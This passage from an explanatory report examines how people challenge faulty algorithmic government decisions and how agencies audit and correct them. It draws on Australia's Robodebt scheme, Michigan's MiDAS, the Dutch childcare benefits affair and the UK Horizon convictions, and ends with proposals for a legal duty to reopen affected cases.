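Very few disputes become lawsuits or formal investigations, but those that do show what people need to win. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in areas such as employment, credit, housing and public benefits. Unlike the insurance and platform figures, this collection includes only cases in which an algorithm played a material part in the decision. By the time of the study, 120 of the cases had ended.

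Stewart classified each case by how much the people bringing it had learned about the system. Full access meant they had its inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or enough comparable cases to test it. Partial access meant they had outputs or could infer patterns from overall data. A favourable outcome could be a judgment, an order, a finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

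| Access to evidence | Favourable outcomes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 of 51 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 of 58 | 97% |
| None | 1 of 11 | 9% |

Good explanations made no visible difference to whether people won. People with access to evidence won more than 90% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, badly or not at all. People lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence. The only success without access came when California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry.

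Stewart doesn't claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a case already looks strong. Stewart's way of finding cases adds to the problem because it brought in regulators' published consent decrees, large settlements and formal findings. These nearly always count as favourable, and well-funded agencies could get the evidence they needed. The 93% success rate with access is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary person's chances.

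The classification may also be partly circular, because Stewart counted people who could make a specific, testable claim about the system as having partial access, and such people were already more likely to win. One researcher did all the classifying, and the study's tables give different counts, 10 and 12, for the cases that failed without access. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still going on.

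All six cases against online platforms failed despite what Stewart describes as full scrutiny of the algorithm. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and concludes that evidence is useless if the law bars the claim regardless. The general point is sound, but two of the six cases are poor examples. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to make Twitter liable for aiding terrorism, and in *Gonzalez v. Google* it declined to consider Section 230. Both rulings concerned the plaintiffs' written allegations, before either side had to hand over evidence, so it is hard to see how the plaintiffs could have fully scrutinized the algorithm.

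Stewart proposes letting people get evidence without suing. After an adverse decision, a person could send up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same version of the system and see whether the result changed. For example, a claimant paid every four weeks could enter the same wage as a monthly salary. If the program then approved her, she could attach the result to her appeal as proof of the fault. Most people would need help deciding what to test, so Stewart suggests standard sets of tests and publicly funded services to run them. Nobody has yet shown how many people would use them.

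### Checking a random sample

To learn how many errors it makes, an office has to look at decisions that nobody has challenged. Suppose staff check n decisions chosen at random and find that a share p are wrong. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95% of the time, is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If they find ten errors in 1,000 decisions, p is 1% and the interval runs from 0.4% to 1.6%. The formula is a little inaccurate with so few errors, and a better method gives 0.5% to 1.8%. Either way, the office can rule out the 10% error rate in the last row of the earlier table, which it could not distinguish from 1% using its appeals.

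A more precise estimate requires many more checks. To estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point, the office would have to check about 1,500 decisions, and to estimate it to within a fifth of a point, about 9,500. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a national agency needs about as many checks as a large city.

Random checks are a poor way to find individual mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewers read 20 appeals and corrected nine errors. Auditors who also recognised 90% of errors would have to read 1,000 random files to find nine.

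Auditors make mistakes too, and this can badly distort the estimate when errors are rare. If they wrongly fault 5% of correct decisions, as the appeal reviewers do, they will flag nine real errors and about 50 false ones in 1,000 files, and the office will estimate its error rate at 5.9%. The office can have a second person independently check the 59 flagged files. If that person is equally reliable, about eight real errors and two or three false ones will remain, close to the true total of ten.

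The share of decisions changed on appeal can be much higher than the share an audit finds to be wrong. The health department's inspector general had experts review a random sample of Medicare Advantage treatment refusals from one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, according to KFF, insurers changed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. Both figures can be right because patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of refusals, probably the stronger cases.

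### Checking risky cases more often

An office can find more errors with the same effort by checking risky cases more often. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 decisions involve unusual pay patterns, and 62 of those are wrong, along with 38 of the other 9,500. If the office checks 250 from each group, it will find, on average, 31 errors among the unusual cases and one among the ordinary ones. A simple random sample of 500 would contain five errors on average.

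The raw result, 32 errors in 500 files, suggests an error rate of 6.4%. To correct for the uneven sampling, the office gives each error a weight equal to one divided by the chance that it would check that file. It checked half of the unusual cases, so each error there counts as two. It checked one in 38 of the ordinary cases, so an error there counts as 38:

31 × 2 + 1 × 38 = 100 errors, or 1%

The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on the single error found in the ordinary files. It would have been 62 if the auditors had found no errors there, and 138 if they had found two. An office should check more ordinary files if it wants a precise overall rate, and more unusual ones if it mainly wants to find and correct errors.

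The method fails if some cases have no chance of selection, because weighting the audited cases can't correct for cases that are never audited. This can easily happen when an office chooses cases using a risk model trained on past appeals. If people paid every four weeks rarely appealed, the model will rate their refusals as safe and the auditors will never see them. Reserving part of every audit for a random sample of all cases prevents this.

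### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An audit can also measure the wrong thing. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, and for years it had a team of lawyers review a random sample of its decisions before sending them out. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus, 2020) used the Board's internal records to study whether these reviews helped.

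Because decisions were selected for review at random, the reviewed ones should have been much like the rest, which allowed a fair comparison. If the lawyers were catching serious errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions to the courts less often, or the courts should have sent fewer of them back. The researchers found no appreciable effect on either.

The Board reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate, while the court above it sent back most of the decisions it heard on appeal. Selection could explain much of that gap, since veterans with strong cases are more likely to go to court, but it can't explain why decisions checked by the Board's quality review programme did no better in court than the rest. Ames and colleagues argue that the programme was designed to produce a good accuracy figure, which conflicted with finding and correcting errors.

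The result suggests that an office should test its own definition of an error, though it doesn't rule out effective audits. The Board could have tested its reviewers by slipping in decisions that the court had already sent back.

### Using appeals and audits together

An auditor who only rereads the file will miss mistakes that the claimant would recognise, such as a wrong pay period. Phoning a few claimants or their employers would reveal some of these mistakes, though it takes longer.

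Audits can measure how many errors the appeals system misses. Suppose the office checks 1,200 random refusals after the deadline for appeals has passed and finds 60 that were wrong. If six of those 60 claimants had appealed, roughly 10% of wrongly refused people use the system. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, but even at 20%, most errors go unchallenged. If the office finds that hardly any of the claimants who didn't appeal understood the letter, it should rewrite the letter. If they understood it but couldn't get proof from an employer, the office should extend the deadline or ask the employer for it directly.

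The same approach would work for Medicare Advantage. Regulators could estimate the share of wrong refusals among the 3.6 million that nobody appealed in 2024 to within about 2.5 percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 1,500. They could also require insurers to record whether software made or recommended each refusal, and compare the error rates of automated and human decisions.

Auditors can also use appeals to decide where to look. If the four-weekly pay fault causes 100 wrongful refusals a day and ten of those people appeal, reviewers will reverse about nine refusals, all for people paid every four weeks. A manager who sees only the totals won't worry about nine reversals among 10,000 decisions. The pattern becomes visible only if reviewers record why each decision was wrong and someone compares the reasons. Auditors can then check a larger sample of people paid every four weeks,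 and would find the same error in nearly every refusal that depended on the income calculation.

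## Correcting every case a faulty rule has touched

After the benefits office learns that its program handles four-weekly pay wrongly, it still has to correct the refusals already made. The program wrongly refused 3,000 people over 30 days, and at nine successful appeals a day, only 270 of them get their money. The office can be sure of reaching the other 2,730 only if it reopens their cases itself.

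### From one appeal to everyone affected

Correcting every affected case takes eight steps. Most depend on records that the office has to create when it makes each decision, before it knows of any fault.

| Step | For the four-weekly pay fault | Records needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Recognise that the error lies in the rule | Reviewers notice that the program treats four-weekly pay as fortnightly | The reason for each reversal and the program version behind each decision |
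| 2. Suspend the rule | Clerks take over claims from people paid every four weeks | A list of every system that uses the rule |
| 3. Find every affected case | Staff search all decisions since the program started | The date, program version and income details for each decision |
| 4. Reopen cases without waiting for applications | The office recalculates each claim and writes to the claimant | The original evidence and a current address |
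| 5. Restore money and status | It pays arrears and treats the claim as valid from the original date | Payments made and missed, and other benefits that depended on this one |
| 6. Correct records passed to others | It tells the housing department that the refusal was wrong | A log of everyone who received the decision |
| 7. Compensate further harm | It pays for loan charges or an eviction | Mostly the claimant's own evidence |
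| 8. Check the replacement | It runs the new program on the 3,000 old cases | Past cases with known correct answers |

The office should suspend the rule before it starts searching for affected cases, or the list will grow while staff work through it. The office should also check that the stop mechanism worked. SBS News' *$548.5 million* describes an Australian system that unlawfully cancelled 964 job seekers' payments. The department head then paused cancellations, but the system cancelled another 45.

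Finding the wrong refusals is easy if the program stored how often each claimant gets paid. If it kept only the monthly income it had calculated, staff can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one. They would have to get pay records from employers or write to everyone refused for having too much income, and many people would not reply.

The office knows how much it failed to pay, so it can send the arrears without asking the claimant for anything. Compensation for further harm is much harder to automate, because the office doesn't know who took out an expensive loan or lost a home as a result.

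### How averaging creates a false debt

Australia took more than four years to stop and begin correcting Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt. By law, however, entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

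Suppose that, under simplified rules, an unemployed person receives $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 in that fortnight. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives 13 × $600 = $7,800.

Her employer reports that she earned $26,000 that year. The program averages this over all 26 fortnights:

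$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 per fortnight

It therefore assumes that she earned $1,000 in each fortnight she was out of work, which would reduce her benefit by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400. Her supposed debt is:

13 × $400 = $5,200

Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $5,720. She owes nothing.

Averaging can create a false debt even if somebody receives benefits all year. A casual worker who earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next might be entitled to no benefit for the first and $600 for the second. The program would assume earnings of $1,000 in both, allow $200 for each, and demand the other $200 back. The method is reliable for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

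Before the scheme began, the department found in a 2014 analysis that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned the same year that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

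Before Robodebt, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 letters a week. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected that most would not respond and that the program would average their income. The department launched the full system without properly evaluating the pilots.

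In the letters, the department asked about earnings from as long as five years before, although it had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. By 27 January 2017 the program had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed online.

### Rulings that changed nothing

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but the notices did not explain the calculation. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private, usually with only the welfare recipient present, and did not publish its decisions.

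In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, recounts that Carney had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two of them.

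The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling and therefore no grounds to appeal. On that view, the department should have stopped averaging. Instead it followed the ruling in that case and kept averaging for everyone else, on the basis that some tribunal members accepted the method. It did the same after later rulings. In May 2018 an official advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

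Kyrou, a judge who was then president of the tribunal, reports that its first tier questioned averaging in 431 decisions from 2016 to 2022 and accepted it in about 114. Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives 424 adverse decisions, and the two counts probably differ only in how they treat a few cases. The University of Sydney (2023) refers to 220 rulings that invalidated Robodebt. This is probably a narrower category, since some of the 431 decisions found only that the department hadn't proved the debt.

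Even the higher total, 545 decisions for and against averaging, amounts to only about one for every 800 people with an averaged debt. But a single ruling by a legal expert should have made the department seek a definitive answer. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted she had never read the key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

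In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it. In 2019 two welfare recipients went to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the first recipient's debt as zero, which ended her case before the court could rule on the method. According to the University of Sydney, the department also wiped the second recipient's debt, but her case continued because the government wouldn't pay interest on the money it had taken.

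By then the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averaged data was not enough to establish a debt. The government settled the second case in November 2019 and agreed to a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging. It formally ended the scheme in June 2020, so some accounts give that as the end date.

More than two and a half years had passed since Carney's ruling. According to the Australian Government, most of the people affected were targeted after early 2017, and the version of the scheme that began then carried out 681,292 reviews. If the department had suspended averaging when Carney ruled, it could have avoided most of the harm.

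### How many people and how much money

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. Other sources give different numbers of people, mostly because they count different groups. The court's figures for the 2021 class action divide its members as follows.

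| Group | People | Shared in the 2021 settlement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had an averaged debt and repaid some or all of it | 381,000 | Yes |
| Had an averaged debt but repaid nothing | 52,000 | No |
| Had a debt recalculated from other evidence and had paid more than they owed | 13,000 | Yes |
| Other debts based on payslips, bank statements or similar evidence | 202,000 | No |
| Total | 648,000 | |

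The first two groups make up the court's 433,000. Adding the third gives 446,000, which may explain why the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* refers to more than 440,000 people. SBS News reports 794,000 debts and 526,000 recipients, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Both groups probably include people whose debts did not rely on averaging. SBS News attributes the A$1.76 billion to its larger group, but that sum better matches the court's 433,000.

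The amounts of money are easier to reconcile. The Royal Commission gives A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts, each within 1% of the court's totals. The refunds are part of the cancelled debts, so the two shouldn't be added together. The "A$1.8 billion settlement" reported in 2020 combines A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts with A$112 million in new money. The often-quoted total of A$2.4 billion also includes the later settlement.

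### Two settlements

The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund everyone whose debt rested wholly or partly on averaging, and cancel whatever they hadn't paid. By the time it settled the class action that November, it had returned A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected. The refunds were quick because the government already knew whom it had charged and how much they had paid.

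The A$112 million settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, 394,000 people received an average of about A$260 each, without having to register. The 202,000 people in the table's last group got nothing and still lost the right to bring similar claims.

The judge in 2021 saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later obtained many documents that the government had not disclosed in the class action. Lawyers used them to argue that senior officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. In 2025, the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation. Justice Beach (2026) approved the settlement on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

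This time people had to register, and those who did can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who repaid an unlawful debt or paid more than they owed. Others with an averaged debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. People can get more through an individual assessment, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, relatives who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to can also claim.

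The fund has to cover A$35 million for the company that financed the case, along with some smaller costs. That leaves about A$440 million, or roughly A$3,800 for each of the 116,000 people who registered. Any unspent money goes back to the government. According to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects fixed payments by March 2027 and individual payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped.

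Even a full refund can come too late to prevent other losses. In 2017, Felicity Button, one of the lead applicants, had her card fail at her baby's medical appointment and found out that A$11,571 had been withdrawn from her bank account. She told SBS News that she eventually got the money back but that the experience had a lasting effect on her.

### Corrections in three other countries

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to automatically accuse people of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged people's earnings, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed benefit, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

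The agency's first review covered 22,427 automated findings and reversed 93% of them. Its fuller review, in 2017, reversed about 85% of 40,195 automated findings and 44% of another 22,589 that involved an employee. The state refunded about $21 million but resisted paying damages, arguing at first that the claimants had sued too late. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek compensation for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to a separate $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024.

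In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, tax officials reclaimed whole allowances from parents because of small errors, such as an unpaid part of the fees. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents often lost their appeals. An office that relied on successful appeals to reveal a faulty rule would therefore have seen little sign of one.

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. About 69,000 parents applied before registration closed at the end of 2023, and officials accepted more than 40,000. The government first expected to spend about €500 million, but its estimate later rose above €5 billion. Flat payments to 40,000 parents would account for only €1.2 billion of that. The government also paid off debts, compensated children and former partners, and assessed larger losses individually. Those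 assessments were still going on in 2026.

In the United Kingdom, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices. Courts had overturned only about 100 of these convictions by early 2024. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 then quashed all remaining convictions that met its conditions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May, the day it became law. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

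A conviction qualified if it was for an offence such as theft, fraud or false accounting, allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. The person had to have been working in a post office that used Horizon, and the alleged offence had to be connected with that work. Nobody had to prove that Horizon had caused the particular shortfall. The Act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld.

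The Act also required ministers to identify and notify the people it cleared, and provided for the correction of court and police records. Those people must apply for compensation, however. They can accept £600,000 or have their losses assessed, but they must first sign a statement that they did not commit the crime. Ministers accepted that the Act might also clear guilty people, and the statement gives some protection against paying them.

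### Automatic redress or individual assessment

The corrections differ in how much they asked of the people they were meant to help.

| Correction | Did people have to apply? | What they received | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt refunds, from 2020 | No | The money the government had collected | About 381,000 people |
| Robodebt settlement, 2021 | No | About A$260 on average | About 394,000 people |
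| Robodebt settlement, 2026 | Yes | A$1,000, A$1,750 or an assessed amount | About 116,000 registered |
| MiDAS review | No | Refunds of about $21 million in total | About 62,800 fraud findings |
| Dutch childcare redress | Yes | At least €30,000 | More than 40,000 of 69,000 applicants |
| Horizon Act | Only for compensation | A cleared record, then £600,000 or an assessed amount | Hundreds of convictions |

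The two Robodebt settlements come closest here to a fair comparison, because they covered many of the same people. The automatic settlement reached more than three times as many people as the later one, which required registration, even though the later one offered much larger payments. Justice Beach gives the registration rate as about 34.4%, which implies that roughly 337,000 people could have registered. Those who did register would be 27% of all 433,000 people with averaged debts.

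Beach declined to treat the rate as a sign of approval or dissatisfaction, noting that many of those affected may struggle with bureaucracy of any kind. That is reasonable when deciding whether a settlement is fair, but the same difficulty is a reason not to make registration a condition of payment. People who found the original letters hard to answer may well have missed the new ones too.

Individual assessment is also expensive. Administering the 2026 settlement will cost an estimated A$56.9 million, or about A$490 for each person who registered, and most of that will probably go on individual assessments. Spending A$490 to assess a claim for A$50,000 can be justified, but it is hard to defend when the claim is for A$1,000.

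Automatic payments also give some people the wrong amount. Some people whose debts were calculated by averaging really had been overpaid, and the 2020 refunds let them keep the money. The government would have needed to ask hundreds of thousands of people for old payslips again to separate them from the rest. A flat payment for further harm gives the same amount to someone who was briefly annoyed and someone who lost a home.

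Large flat payments can slow down redress if people have to apply for them, because even those who are unlikely to qualify have a reason to apply. A parent with a 10% chance of qualifying for €30,000 has an expected gain of €3,000. The Dutch authorities had to check every application, including those of more than 25,000 people they did not accept. If the government had automatically sent a smaller payment to everyone in its records, there would have been no applications to check, but it would have needed reliable records of whom it had wronged.

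These cases support automatic correction for anything an office can calculate from its records, such as refunds, arrears and interest. A modest flat payment can compensate for the stress that nearly everyone suffered. People with serious losses should also be able to request an individual assessment without giving up the automatic payment while they wait.

A government can also avoid recalculating by making the old rule lawful. Until 2020 Australia's welfare agency used a different method, income apportionment, which spread earnings across two or more fortnights if it was unclear when someone had earned them. An ombudsman found this unlawful in 2023. The method may have affected 5.5 million debts worth A$4.4 billion, held by around three million people. In September 2025 the government introduced a bill to validate the old calculations and pay affected people a flat A$600.

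The minister, Tanya Plibersek, argued that reopening the debts would cause distress and take staff away from current services. Her argument is partly persuasive for debts that are decades old, and A$600 would be more than many people lost. But the average is about A$1,470 per person, and someone whose debt was wrong by several thousand dollars would lose the right to a proper correction. The bill would be fairer if it let people choose to have their debts recalculated.

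### Why institutions resist

Settling an individual appeal costs far less than correcting a rule. The average Robodebt was about A$4,070, so cancelling that amount in each of the 431 tribunal cases that went against the government would have cost about A$1.75 million, compared with A$1.763 billion for cancelling everyone's debts. An agency that looks only at its budget therefore has a strong reason to cancel the debts of people who appeal and keep collecting from those who don't. Robodebt belonged to a package of measures that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

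A general correction can also expose the people who approved the rule. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), one of them, a former deputy secretary, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman's report that year did not question the legality of averaging, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

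An agency can have honest reasons for not correcting every case as soon as it loses one. In Australia, a first-tier ruling did not bind the tribunal in other cases, and more than a hundred decisions went the department's way. An agency that refunded everybody after its first defeat might pay out large sums because of one mistaken ruling. It can avoid that risk by quickly taking a test case to a higher tribunal or court, and not collecting disputed debts in the meantime. The Australian department instead avoided a higher ruling and kept collecting.

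Staff may also fail to notice that separate appeals stem from the same faulty rule. The people who handle appeals usually don't write the rules, and a team judged by how quickly it closes cases has little reason to look for what those cases have in common.

### Making correction compulsory

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. Kyrou, speaking while the legislation was still before Parliament, described five changes meant to prevent another Robodebt:

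- The new tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems, and summarise this work in a public annual report.
- A senior panel can hear cases that raise important issues. Other tribunal members must normally take its decisions into account in similar cases.
- A revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems and report to Parliament through the Attorney-General.
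- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or have major implications for government policy.

Kyrou believed that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, since secrecy had allowed the department to ignore so many rulings. He acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a decision by the senior panel if it settled the case on terms that favoured the applicant, much as the department ended the first Federal Court case. The president could then alert ministers and the Council.

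None of the five changes requires an agency to reopen cases it has already decided. Robodebt's victims got their refunds only after court action, and the second settlement depended on a company willing to finance the case. Beach accepted that no other funder was likely to have taken it. A fault that costs each person A$50 might never attract a funder, even if it affected a million people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) also recommended that the government consider a general law on automated decisions. The law would require departments to explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A separate body could audit the systems. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on such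 a law from November 2024 to January 2025. In March 2026 Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

These proposals would make faulty rules easier to find, but the recommendation does not include a duty to correct past cases. A law could add that duty and set a deadline. For example, after a tribunal rejected a rule, the agency might have 90 days either to appeal or to suspend the rule and start reopening every case the rule had affected. If the agency appealed, it would have to stop collecting disputed debts until the appeal was decided. Under such a law, the Australian department would have had to choose by June 2017.
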